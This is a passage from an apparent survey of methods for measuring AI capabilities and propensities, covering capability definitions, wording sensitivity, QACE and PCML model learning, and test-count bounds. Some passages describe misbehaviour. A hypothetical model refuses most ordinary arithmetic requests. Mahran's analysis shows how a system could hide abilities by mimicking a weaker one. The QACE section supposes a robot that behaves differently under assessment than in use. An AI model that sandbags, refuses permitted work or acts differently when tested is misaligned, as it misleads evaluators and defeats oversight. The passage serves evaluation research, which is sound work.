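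### Capability as success when the system tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from what they take to be the usual working notion, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some background conditions, such as a prompt format. This notion counts the wording-sensitive model as able to add, but it can also count a model that has memorised the test. They compare such a model to a man who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries only because he has already seen each vase with its label.

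Under one definition, a model can do a task if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". An output counts as an attempt at addition if addition explains it better than any alternative does, so "tries" does not imply that the model has intentions. One way to check is to see whether the output changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the phrasing changes.

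Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model would also output 57 for 24 + 34, so it was not attempting addition. Now suppose the user instead tells the model to output a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to output 57. Replacing the plus sign with "plus" may produce a different number even though the sum is the same, which would again show that the model was not attempting addition.

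The assessor runs many queries under several sets of conditions and discards every output that fails the check. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. The refusing model passes because the assessor discards its refusals and 98% of its remaining answers are correct. The memorising model fails when the assessor changes a published sum into an unpublished one. Harding and Sharadin would still say it has a narrower ability in a deployment where only published sums come up.

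Harding and Sharadin apply the same account to models trained on human ratings to be less harmful. They argue that this training mostly changes how often a model attempts harmful tasks, and leaves its success when it does attempt them largely intact. The account is harder to apply to a model that never attempts such tasks under any conditions, because the assessor then discards every output and has nothing left to judge. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that training removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible amendment: some action leading to success must be practically available to the model, meaning that the model is likely enough to take it. But then a model can lose an ability just by becoming less likely to attempt the task.

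The check is also less suited to tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input changes the correct output, so the assessor may find no irrelevant changes to make.

| Model | Average score, all sums | Ability estimate, published test | Disposition | Success when it tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording-sensitive | 54% | 0.16 | Can add; wording interferes | Can add |
| Refusing | 9.8% | −2.2 | Can add; tends to decline | Can add |
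| Memorising | 6.2% | No finite value | Can recall, not add | Cannot add, except where only published sums occur |
| One-in-a-hundred | 1% | −4.6 | Very weak at best | Cannot add reliably |

The accounts differ most over the model that refuses, and which verdict is more useful depends on who needs it. A hospital has little use for a robot that refuses nine out of ten orders, even if it carries out the tenth well. A regulator worried about misuse needs to know what the model could do if someone found a prompt that stops the refusals.

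A yes-or-no verdict is least helpful for a model that succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds, one near zero for tasks that are effectively out of reach and a higher one for tasks a model solves reliably, and a 1% success rate can fall between them. At that rate, someone who can check the answers and make 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. This doesn't help a patient waiting for insulin, but it could be enough for someone trying to break into a computer. Harding and Sharadin likewise accept that for some harmful capabilities a single success may be cause for concern. An assessor can inform readers concerned with either kind of case by reporting the success probability per attempt.

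### How much the choice of theory changes the results

Jo and Wilson compare five theories of capability, all developed for people. Besides classical test theory and item response theory, they discuss cognitive diagnostic models, which list the skills each question requires and allow for slips and lucky guesses. Bayesian network skill models add dependencies between skills. Response-time models also use speed. An AI system's speed may reflect its hardware more than its ability, although the amount of reasoning it produces could be informative.

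These theories treat errors as random, whereas a language model's errors often depend systematically on wording. Jo and Wilson add a term for this:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ,

where s(xᵢ) is the shift in the score on question i caused by its particular wording xᵢ. Averaging recovers θᵢ only if these shifts cancel out across all the ways people would naturally phrase the question. Most benchmarks have one wording per question, so nothing cancels.

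They tested seven small open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on eight tasks such as deciding which of two words has more letters. For each question they sampled 20 rewordings. Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over rewordings by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. On a single question, performance typically varied by 10 to 50 points from one wording to another. Rewording also reversed some rankings. On questions about causation, smaller Qwen and Gemma models beat larger ones from the same families with the original wording but lost to them with the rewordings. For GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, the gap was at most about 8 points on movie recommendations and somewhat larger on graduate-level science questions. These models are all far behind the best of late 2026, so the figures may not apply to newer models, but an assessor can repeat the check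 on any model that accepts text.

The estimates also depended on which skills the analysis included. In one analysis, poor movie recommendations could lower only the estimate of a model's social reasoning. When Jo and Wilson added world knowledge as a skill, the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly, although the answers were the same. They propose that evaluators publish a card stating what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under another plausible theory.

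### What a system tends to do

The refusing model has a propensity as well as a capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Under the functional definition in the previous section, a refusal rate also counts as a capability if the judge scores refusals, so an assessor who uses that definition has to distinguish propensities from capabilities separately.

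Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, describe both with one formula. More of a capability never reduces success, but a system can have too much of a propensity. Consider a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so only a system with moderate risk aversion makes the best choice. Each question therefore has a band of suitable propensities, from l to u, in place of a single difficulty:

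P = A · σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ)).

Here θ is the system's position on the propensity scale, for example from −3 (reckless) to +3 (cautious). The slope a′ is steeper for narrow bands, and A makes the probability 1 in the middle of the band. For a band from −2 to 2 and a basic slope of 1, the probability of success is 1 at θ = 0, about 0.54 at θ = 2 and 0.17 at θ = 3. If the band has no upper limit, the formula reduces to the two-parameter formula of item response theory.

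Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then tested whether propensities help predict success. They trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, first using only ratings of the capabilities each question demands, then adding ratings of the propensities. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure; guessing gives 0.5. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, adding the propensity ratings raised the average AUROC for neutrally prompted models from 0.673 to 0.693.

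They repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks with twelve models. When the classifier had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, propensities improved AUROC by only 0.0015, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). On benchmarks it had not seen, the gain was 0.019 (p = 0.0068), and AUROC rose for ten of the twelve models. This gain is small, but it is on unfamiliar tasks, where an assessor of a taskable system most needs help.

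The method depends on knowing the right band for each question. Romero and colleagues extended it to 28 propensities, including altruism and the need for power. One language model wrote questions for intended bands, and another estimated each question's band without seeing the intended one. The intended and estimated bands matched exactly on 30.5% of 8,374 questions and were within one level of each other at both ends on 83.2%. A one-level difference can still matter a lot, since in the example above it separates a success probability of 0.54 from one of 0.17.

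### Why failure need not show inability

If "can" means that a system reliably succeeds under some conditions, an assessor establishes that a system can do a task by finding one such set of conditions and ruling out memorisation. Failures rule out only the conditions the assessor tried, so a model that fails with 20 wordings of a prompt may still succeed with another.

Harding and Sharadin suggest that if a small amount of extra training makes a model succeed at a task, it probably had the ability already, although an assessor with only black-box access usually can't train the model. For tasks too dangerous to test, Voudouris and colleagues propose measuring performance on harmless tasks with similar demands and extrapolating from the results. They note that the main difficulty is identifying demands common to both kinds of task.

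More searching may also fail if the system can hide what it can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) analyses this in terms of which inputs the system and the assessor can tell apart. If a system can't distinguish a 6 from an 8, it must give the same answer to 16 + 1 and 18 + 1, and an assessor who tries both will notice. But a system that makes every distinction the assessor makes, and more, can ignore the extra ones and respond exactly as a weaker system would, so the assessor can't tell the two apart. Mahran concludes that behavioural tests can establish a minimum level of discrimination but not a maximum, unless the assessor assumes that the system is cooperating.

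This result concerns telling inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task. For example, a program that copies its input can distinguish every sum without solving any of them. Mahran's proof also assumes that a system can compute whatever response the imitation requires, but a real system might make mistakes that reveal the imitation.

### Whether behaviour is enough

An assessor may object that only behaviour matters, because the hospital wants to know whether drugs will arrive, and whether the robot "really" has an ability makes no difference to the patients. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) gives this view some support by arguing that what counts as a capability depends on the measurement operations and scales that evaluators choose.

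The rival accounts are also closer to this position than they may seem. Harding and Sharadin's check for trying uses only inputs and outputs, and Voudouris and colleagues hold that measuring a disposition doesn't require knowing how the system works internally. An assessor can reproduce most of these accounts' verdicts by changing which questions are scored. Testing on new sums exposes the memorising model. The refusing model's score rises to 98% if only the questions it answers are counted, and the wording-sensitive model's score rises to 98% if every sum is written with a plus sign.

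The objection does not justify recording scores alone. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines benchmarks where scores are now too high to separate models well, and finds that the transcripts still contain information about capability. In some domains, that information was in the models' reasoning and tool use. Transcripts are also behaviour, so the finding is a reason to look at more behaviour rather than to reject a behavioural definition.

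Harding and Sharadin point out that no behavioural test can separate two capabilities that produce the same outputs under all conditions, such as genuine understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words occur together. A hospital can ignore that difference, but not one that appears only under conditions the laboratory didn't test. Scores on a well-specified task family may be enough to estimate how often next year's orders will succeed. But if a regulator asks whether any prompt could get a model to help build a weapon, the family includes prompts nobody has written yet, so the assessor needs a justified assumption about how behaviour changes from one prompt to another.

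## Learning a readable description of a system by asking it questions

An assessor might assume that a robot's behaviour depends only on a few facts its user can name, such as where things are and whether the battery is charged. The assessor can then find out what the robot does under different combinations of these facts, and predict how it will handle untested goals. Pulkit Verma, Siddharth Srivastava and colleagues have published methods for this since 2021. Their assessments produce a model rather than a score. The model lists, in the user's vocabulary, what the system can do, under which conditions and with what results.

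### How the model describes a robot

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) uses the example of a café robot that carries plates and cans between a counter and tables. One of its instructions is pick-item, which takes a location and an item. The staff cannot learn from the name alone when the robot can pick something up or what might go wrong.

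The vocabulary consists of predicates, which are statements that are true or false of particular objects. The café robot's vocabulary has five: the robot is at a location, its arm is empty, it has charge, an item is at a location, and the robot is holding an item. Each predicate comes with a program that checks whether it is true.

The robot runs in a simulator that records the exact position and orientation of every object. An abstraction function turns this concrete state into an abstract state, which lists only the predicates that are true. For example, the abstract state is the same whether a can is in the middle of a table or near its edge.

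The description of pick-item has four preconditions, all of which must hold before the robot can carry out the instruction. Its arm must be empty, it must have charge, it must be at the stated location, and the item must be there too. One of three effects then follows:

| Probability | Effect |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | The robot holds the item, so its arm is no longer empty and the item is no longer at the location |
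| 0.2 | The robot loses its charge |
| 0.1 | Nothing changes |

The staff can use these figures to predict what will happen in cases the assessor never tested. For example, if they tell the robot to try again whenever nothing changes, it will end up holding the item with probability 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 78%, and otherwise it will run out of charge. A planning program can combine several such descriptions to predict whether the robot can clear a whole table.

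Verma and colleagues call pick-item a capability, a high-level behaviour that the system can perform on request. Wu and colleagues use the word for a quantity computed from scored responses. The two uses are compatible. If each pair of an abstract state and an instruction is treated as a task, and a judge reports the next abstract state, then the table of all the resulting probabilities is a capability in Wu and colleagues' sense.

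### Sound and complete models

In Verma and colleagues' capability assessment task, the assessor receives the predicates with their programs, the names of the capabilities, and a black-box system. The environment may be random, but it must be static and fully observable, so that the assessor can always tell which predicates are true. The assessor must learn the system's transition model T′ and express it in the given predicates. T′ gives the probability P(s′ | s, c) that capability c leads from abstract state s to abstract state s′.

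A learned model M is sound if every transition with nonzero probability in M also has nonzero probability in T′. It is complete if the reverse holds. For example, a model in which the café robot can pick up a can while the robot's battery is flat is not sound, and a model that leaves out the risk of losing charge is not complete. M is correct if it is sound and complete and its probabilities equal those of T′.

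Since a learned model is rarely exactly correct, Verma and colleagues also measure how far off it is. Their variational distance is

δ(T′, M) = (1/|D|) · Σ |P_T′(s′ | s, c) − P_M(s′ | s, c)|,

summed over a set D of test transitions. Suppose a learned model gives the three effects of pick-item probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. If D contains each effect once, the distance is (0.04 + 0.04 + 0) / 3, or about 0.027.

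### How QACE chooses its questions

An assessor cannot check every possible description in turn. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Asking the Right Questions*, calculate that two instructions and five yes-or-no facts already allow 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, descriptions, even if nothing is random. They therefore settle one detail at a time. Their 2021 algorithm handles systems in which each instruction has a single fixed result. QACE (Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation), the algorithm from 2023, extends the idea to random results:

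1. Start with a model that contains the names of the capabilities but no preconditions or effects.
2. Pick a predicate and a location in the model, which is either the precondition or the effect of one capability.
3. Write three candidate models that differ only there. In a precondition, the predicate must be true, must be false, or does not matter. In an effect, it becomes true, becomes false, or stays as it was.
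4. Take two of the candidates and find a query for which they predict different responses.
5. Run the query on the system and discard any candidate whose prediction was wrong.
6. Repeat until one candidate remains, then move on to the next predicate and location.
7. When every location is settled, estimate the probability of each effect as its share of the recorded runs.

A query consists of a starting state, a policy, a stopping condition, a limit on the number of steps, and the number of runs, η. The policy specifies which instruction to give in each situation. For example, if the arm is empty and there is an item on the table, the instruction is to pick it up, and if the robot is holding an item, the instruction is to move to the dishwasher. The robot only has to follow the policy in the simulator and does not need a description of its own preconditions.

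QACE finds the query in step 4 by solving a planning problem. It keeps two copies of the café and updates each using a different candidate. The goal is to reach a point where the copies differ, or where only one candidate permits the next instruction. An ordinary planning program for uncertain outcomes can then search for a policy that reaches this goal.

### One round by hand

Verma and colleagues work through a round for the robot's instruction to move, and the same steps apply to pick-item. Suppose the assessor has already found a state s in which the robot can pick up a soda can. In s, the robot and the can are both at the counter, the arm is empty and the battery is charged. The candidates for the predicate "has charge" in pick-item's precondition are M_T (the battery must be charged), M_F (it must be flat) and M_I (charge does not matter).

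To separate M_T from M_F, the assessor tells the robot to pick up the can in s. M_T permits this and M_F does not. The robot carries out the instruction, so the assessor discards M_F.

M_T and M_I make the same prediction in s, so the next query has to reach a state where they differ, which is s with a flat battery. Pick-item can produce this state, because one attempt in five drains the battery and leaves the can on the counter. M_I permits a second attempt from there and M_T does not. The robot cannot carry out the second attempt, so the assessor discards M_I and records that pick-item requires charge. This inference is safe because the two states differ only in charge. If the can had also moved, its new position could have caused the failure.

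A robot that cannot carry out the instruction leaves the can where it was, but so does an able robot in 10% of attempts. The assessor needs either an error message or repeated runs to tell these cases apart. The chance that an able robot leaves everything unchanged in five runs out of five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

The version of the café robot that Verma and colleagues tested has five predicates and four capabilities, which makes 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 combinations of predicate and location. The number of queries grows in proportion to this product, not to the number of possible models. Finding a state like s can take exponential time in the worst case, although it was fast in their experiments.

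### What the theorems guarantee

Both theorems in the 2023 paper assume that some set of predicates P can express the system's true transition model. Theorem 1 concerns the model QACE learns before it adds probabilities. That model is sound if the assessor's predicates are a subset of P, and also complete if they are exactly P.

By Theorem 2, which concerns the probabilities, the learned model becomes correct as the number of runs η goes to infinity if three conditions hold. The assessor's predicates must be exactly P, the model from the earlier steps must be sound and complete, and every effect must be identifiable. An effect is identifiable if there is a state from which the assessor can tell by the result which effect occurred. Pick-item's effects are identifiable because holding the can, losing charge and no change all look different.

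Theorem 1 does not specify a number of runs, but its proof relies on each possible effect occurring at least once. Verma and colleagues calculate that, for a system with five predicates, QACE observes each capability at least 2 × 5 × η times, or 50 times at their setting of η = 5. If the robot spilled a drink in one pick-up out of 100, there would be about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing no spills in 50 runs, and the learned model would then leave them out. With 50 runs, the estimate of the 0.7 success rate would also have a standard error of about 0.06. The theorems therefore do not provide an (ε, δ) guarantee for the number of runs that an assessor can carry out in practice.

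### Tests on simulated agents

Verma and colleagues tested QACE on five simulated agents: the café robot, a warehouse robot, a driver that may get a flat tyre, an emergency responder and a lift controller. For each agent, QACE learned from one small problem with at most seven objects, and they tested the learned model on larger problems. The variational distance was close to zero for all five.

The experiments compared QACE with GLIB, an existing method that learns by setting goals far from the starting state and having the agent try to reach them. Each method ran 30 times on each of four agents. The café robot was left out because GLIB could not work with its control software. One version of GLIB, GLIB-G, stopped improving at an accuracy that QACE reached with at most 4% as many samples. QACE also finished much sooner on three of the four agents, but GLIB was slightly faster on the warehouse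 robot.

This comparison used a rougher measure of accuracy. For each of 3,500 real transitions, Verma and colleagues drew one result from the learned model and checked whether it matched the real one. Even a perfect model often fails this check. For pick-item, two independent draws differ with probability 1 − (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or 46%. The scores are therefore informative only when compared with the true model's score, which the paper also plots.

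Four of the five agents come from standard planning problems whose rules are already written in predicates, so a perfect description existed for QACE to find. The café robot is a harder test because its software works with continuous positions and computes its movements as it runs.

Experiments from the 2021 paper show why the assessor should choose the queries instead of just watching the system. On ten deterministic planning problems, the earlier algorithm needed between 17 and 535 queries. Verma and colleagues compared it with FAMA, which learns from records of behaviour, in this case random ones. FAMA sometimes came close to the right model sooner, but its accuracy kept fluctuating as it added false preconditions. Records can also be incomplete. If staff charge the café robot every night, the records never include what it does with a flat battery.

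### Discovering capabilities that nobody named

QACE needs a list of instructions, but a taskable system may accept goals without offering such a list. What the system can achieve also depends on its planning and learning software as well as its basic actions. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022) illustrates this with a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*. The player's basic actions are keystrokes, but a user would want to know whether the system can defeat the monster or open the door.

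The algorithm gives the system random tasks and records every state the system passes through. It translates these states into the user's vocabulary and removes consecutive repeats, so ten keystrokes may be reduced to one visible change. Each remaining change becomes a candidate capability. The algorithm then replaces specific objects with variables and merges candidates that match. In one case, the result was a capability that users would recognise as defeating a monster: if the player is next to a living monster, the player can reach a state in which the monster is dead and its cell is empty.

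These first descriptions may lack preconditions, so the algorithm completes them with queries like those in the 2021 work. It gives the system a series of waypoints and records whether the system can get from each one to the next by its own methods. The algorithm uses waypoints because the system wouldn't recognize the new capabilities as instructions.

Verma and colleagues prove that, given infinitely many random records, the algorithm discovers every capability expressible in the vocabulary with probability 1. The proof assumes that the system is deterministic and that each capability has some chance of appearing in the records. It also assumes local connectivity, meaning that the system can get between any two concrete states that look the same in the user's vocabulary. The game's vocabulary does not include which way the player is facing, but states that differ only in this respect meet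 the condition if the player can turn around.

They also tested whether people could use the descriptions. They recruited 108 participants online and analysed the responses of 84. Of these, 43 read descriptions of six discovered capabilities and 41 read descriptions of the keystrokes. Each participant saw five pairs of game images and chose the sequence that would lead from the first image to the second. The capability group answered more questions correctly and took less time, and the difference in time was statistically significant on all five questions. Some of this advantage may have come from comparing shorter sequences, since the keystroke options could have a dozen steps or more. The study supports describing a system by its capabilities, but it did not test whether readers could judge when the system is safe to use.

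Verma, Karia and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work had assumed either fixed results or known names. Their workshop paper, *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity*, extended discovery to systems with random results.

### Testing agents that run on language models

*Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to a wider range of systems, including agents controlled by language models. It identifies each capability by an intent, a fact the system should make true, such as "this spot is clean". A capability's results may depend on the starting state, and its conditions may contain "or" as well as "and". In one example, a robot can clean a spot if it has the vacuum cleaner and is either charged or at its charger. QACE's preconditions cannot express the "or" in that condition.

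The PCML algorithm builds two models from its observations. The pessimistic model makes predictions only for abstract states in which PCML has already tried the capability. The optimistic model extends each observed pattern of results to every state that has not shown a different pattern. The assessor is missing information wherever the two models differ.

PCML uses Monte Carlo tree search to find a policy that makes its two models' predictions differ as much as possible. The search simulates many sequences of capabilities and concentrates on the promising ones. PCML then runs the chosen policy on the real agent 25 times, adds the results to its data and rebuilds both models. It stops when time runs out or 20 queries in a row produce nothing new, and returns the pessimistic model.

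Bramblett and colleagues compared PCML with a baseline that used random sequences of capabilities. For an agent that used GPT-4.1-mini to move through a small grid with keys, doors and lava, PCML's models had about 60% lower variational distance than the baseline's. The reduction was also about 60% for an agent trained by reinforcement learning in a cooking game. It was about 20% for an agent that used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to choose actions for a simulated robot arm with blocks on a table, and this agent's behaviour was extremely variable. For these comparisons, the researchers removed rules under which the agent failed to achieve its intent, so the results are little evidence of how well PCML predicts complete failures.

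The learned models revealed odd limitations. The grid agent reached the north-west quarter in only 10% of attempts, and on the way it picked up a key and opened a door that it did not need. It fetched the blue key in 80% of attempts when it started in the north-west, but failed when it started close to the key. An average success rate would not have shown that the result depended on where the agent started. The arm put the green block on the yellow one in about 6% of attempts, and in 40% it picked up the whole tower. These failures may be out of date, since much stronger language models are available in late 2026.

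QACE's description of pick-item applies to any item at any table, so a test with seven objects can cover a larger café. Bramblett and colleagues tried to generalise over objects in the same way, but the resulting models predicted poorly because the grid agent could fetch the key from some quarters and not from others, even when the connections between them were the same. PCML therefore describes capabilities only for particular objects. Without generalisation, 20 yes-or-no facts give about a million abstract states, and the pessimistic model makes no prediction for a state in which PCML never tried the capability.

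They prove that if the vocabulary is adequate and every possible effect has appeared in every state, then the pessimistic and optimistic models match the true one as soon as they agree with each other. The second condition is essential. Suppose the assessor has tried a capability 25 times in every state, and in one state each attempt has a 1% chance of a harmful result. With probability 0.99²⁵, or about 78%, that result never appears there, and the two models can then agree completely while both are wrong.

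### Which assumptions remain

*User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* (Srivastava and Verma) lists five assumptions behind the basic approach: the user's vocabulary matches the simulator's, the system provides a list of its capabilities, the system does not change, its results are deterministic, and the environment is fully observable. The methods also need a simulator and a system that responds to queries as it would to real orders. Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. For example, *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Black-Box Taskable AI Systems* (Verma, 2024) describes a method that revises an old model after the system changes, a problem covered in a later section.

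| Assumption | Work that relaxes it |
|---|---|
| Every instruction has one fixed result | Verma and colleagues (QACE), Verma and colleagues (discovery with random results), Bramblett and colleagues |
| The system provides a list of capabilities | Verma and colleagues (the game), Verma and colleagues (discovery with random results), Bramblett and colleagues |
| Preconditions contain no "or" | Bramblett and colleagues |
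| The system does not change | The revision method that Verma describes |
| The vocabulary is as precise as the simulator | Verma and colleagues (the game), given local connectivity |
| The assessor can observe every relevant fact | None of these |
| A simulator is available | None of these in their experiments |
| The system responds to queries as it would in use | None of these |

A model can be sound even if its vocabulary is inadequate. Suppose the café's vocabulary has no predicate for charge. QACE could still find the other three preconditions of pick-item, but staff reading the resulting description would conclude that a robot with a flat battery can pick up a can. The model would still be sound in the sense of Theorem 1, which guarantees only that the stated conditions are genuine.

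A coarse vocabulary can also make the probabilities misleading. Suppose the robot always succeeds with cans at the front of the counter and never with cans behind the coffee machine, but the vocabulary describes both places as "at the counter". If the laboratory puts half of the cans in each place, it will report a success rate of 50%. A café that keeps all its cans behind the machine will see a success rate of 0%. Local connectivity fails here, because the robot cannot move a can from the back to the front. The assessor could add a predicate for reachable cans, but only if someone suspects that reach matters.

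All these methods take the vocabulary as given and leave the problem of learning one to other researchers. This is a bigger gap for a digital assistant than for a robot, since no simple program can check whether an email is tactful. In the 2021 experiments, the algorithm learned correct models of two simulated agents from images, but Verma and colleagues had written a classifier for each predicate. They left noisy classifiers to future work.

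Full observability is realistic in a simulator, which can report every position, but much less so on a hospital ward. It is also harder to achieve when the system has a memory. Bramblett and colleagues define a system's behaviour as depending only on the state of the environment and the intent. A language-model agent that keeps notes from earlier jobs may behave differently in two situations that look identical to the assessor. Clearing the notes before each run makes the results comparable, but the learned model then describes only how the agent behaves without them.

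The simulator has to return to chosen states, sometimes hundreds of times, and its errors carry over into the learned model, as Verma and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 paper. In 2023 they suggest that an assessor could query a real robot directly where mistakes are harmless, but they leave open how to decide when that is safe. Simulators are still a practical option because developers already use them for testing and, according to the 2022 paper on discovering capabilities, a provider could give an assessor access to one without revealing its own software.

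The last assumption is that the system tries to do what it is asked. The simulator records what happened, so a robot cannot falsely claim to have picked up a can. But it could refuse during the assessment and obey in the café, or the reverse. QACE is especially vulnerable to this because it never reconsiders a discarded candidate. If the robot refuses to pick up cans near a window only during testing, and the vocabulary includes windows, QACE will record a precondition that does not apply in normal use. PCML keeps counts of all results, so one misleading run has little effect on its probabilities, but consistently misleading behaviour would distort them just as badly.

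## What a finite number of tests can establish

QACE's guarantees hold only as the number of runs goes to infinity, and a laboratory can run only a finite number of tests. With several hundred random tests, it can estimate any system's average success rate to within 5 percentage points, but no practical number of tests can establish that an arbitrary system never fails.

### One distribution of tasks

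The laboratory's margin of about 2 points for 400 deliveries relied on a bell curve as an approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, gives a margin that holds exactly for any number of tests. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states it for sums of bounded independent variables. For the mean L̄ of n independent scores between 0 and 1 with expected value μ, it becomes

Pr( |L̄ − μ| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

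To obtain an (ε, δ) guarantee, the assessor sets the right-hand side to at most δ and solves for n:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.05, this gives 738 tests. Increasing confidence by reducing δ to 0.005 raises the number only to 1,199.

The formula includes neither the number of possible tasks nor any property of the system. The same 738 random orders are enough whether staff can give the robot three kinds of order or three trillion, and whether its software is a short program or a huge neural network. Wu and colleagues point out that the guarantee requires only that the orders be drawn independently from the distribution the claim is about.

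This generality makes the margin wider. For 400 deliveries, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a margin of 6.8 percentage points, because it has to cover the case where results vary most, a robot that succeeds half the time. The bell-curve calculation uses the variation that the laboratory observed.

### No failures in 3,000 tests

An assessor who has seen no failures can say more. If each test fails with probability p, then n independent tests all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor finds the p for which this probability equals δ, and can reject any higher failure rate because it would make a clean record even less likely. The upper limit is

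p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For δ = 0.05, this bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So if a system passes all 3,000 tests, its failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives a weaker bound of 2.2% from the same results.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the number of prompts needed to detect failures at a given rate with the sizes of eight public test suites for language models. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely cited suite. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 prompts, but the largest suite has only 2,100. For a failure rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough. Kaur therefore argues that safety benchmarks are adequate for common failures and far too small for rare ones, and rejects the view that they are nearly worthless.

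Prompts written from the same template form clusters. If each template produces 25 prompts and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, then 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 880 independent ones by Kaur's approximate correction. This raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%.

The calculation also assumes that the assessor fixed n in advance. If the results influence when testing stops, *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) recommends confidence sequences, which remain valid no matter when the assessor stops. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* derives a sequential test with planned early stopping that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. It also finds that several widely cited evaluations reporting no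 dangerous capability ran too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

As the tolerable failure rate falls, the number of tests a system must pass without a failure becomes impractical. A limit of one failure in a billion requires about 3 billion such tests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

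### Many environments at once

Suppose the laboratory wants to tell each of 50 hospitals how often the robot would fail on that hospital's mix of orders. Each mix is an environment in Wu and colleagues' sense. With probability at least 1 − δ, all 50 estimates must be within ε of the true failure rates at once.

Wu and colleagues prove that this can take as many tests as 50 separate assessments. In their construction, each hospital places a single kind of order that no other hospital places. For each kind, an independent coin toss decides whether the robot fails with probability ½ + 2ε or ½ − 2ε. With ε = 0.05, these are 0.6 and 0.4, so an assessor who estimates every failure rate to within 0.05 can also tell how each coin landed. Determining the result of one hospital's coin toss takes on the order of 1/ε² tests, which give no information about the other hospitals. For m hospitals the total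 is therefore on the order of m/ε², or 20,000 here, ignoring constant factors. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help. Estimating only the failure rate at the worst hospital is no easier, since any of the 50 could be the worst.

Real hospitals place many of the same orders, so one test can inform several estimates. The χ²-radius measures how well a single mix of test orders can serve all the environments. For an environment p and a test mix q, the χ² divergence is

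χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(z) · (p(z)/q(z) − 1)², summed over all items z.

The divergence of p from q is 0 if the two mixes are identical, and large if p gives a lot of weight to items that q rarely produces. Each possible q has a maximum divergence across the environments in the set. The radius V is the smallest maximum the assessor can achieve by choosing q.

Suppose there are 20 kinds of order and each hospital places only 10 of them, all equally often, but which 10 varies by hospital. Let q produce all 20 kinds equally often. For any hospital, p/q is 2 for the kinds it places and 0 for the rest, so the squared term is always 1 and the divergence is 1. The radius is therefore at most 1. If the 50 hospitals had no orders in common, the best q would give each hospital a fiftieth of the tests, and the radius would be 49.

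The assessor can then use one set of tests for every hospital:

1. Draw n orders from q, run them and record each loss L, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.
2. For a given hospital, multiply each loss by p(z)/q(z). In the example, this means counting failures double on the kinds of order the hospital places and ignoring the other kinds.
3. Average the results, then repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next hospital without running any new tests.

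If r(z) is the expected loss on item z, the expected value of the weighted average is Σ q(z) · (p(z)/q(z)) · r(z). The q(z) cancels, leaving Σ p(z) · r(z), which is the hospital's failure rate.

Large weights make this average noisier, since a few heavily weighted orders can dominate it. The average square of a weighted loss is at most 1 + V. To limit the effect of extreme values, Wu and colleagues split the tests into blocks, average within each block and report the median of the block averages. They prove that the number of tests needed is at most on the order of

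(1 + V) · ln(m/δ) / ε².

With m = 50, ε = δ = 0.05 and V = 1, this is 2 × 6.9 / 0.0025, or about 5,500 tests, compared with 20,000 for unrelated hospitals.

Both figures ignore constant factors, which can change the comparison at this scale. The proof uses blocks of 8(1 + V)/ε², or 6,400, tests and needs 13 blocks to make the error probability small enough for all 50 hospitals, for a total of 83,200 tests. Testing each hospital separately would take about 76,000 by Hoeffding's inequality, so the general theorem is too loose to show that sharing tests reduces the total for 50 hospitals. But no weight in the example exceeds 2, so the assessor can apply Hoeffding's inequality to the plain weighted averages, and then 6,081 shared tests are enough.

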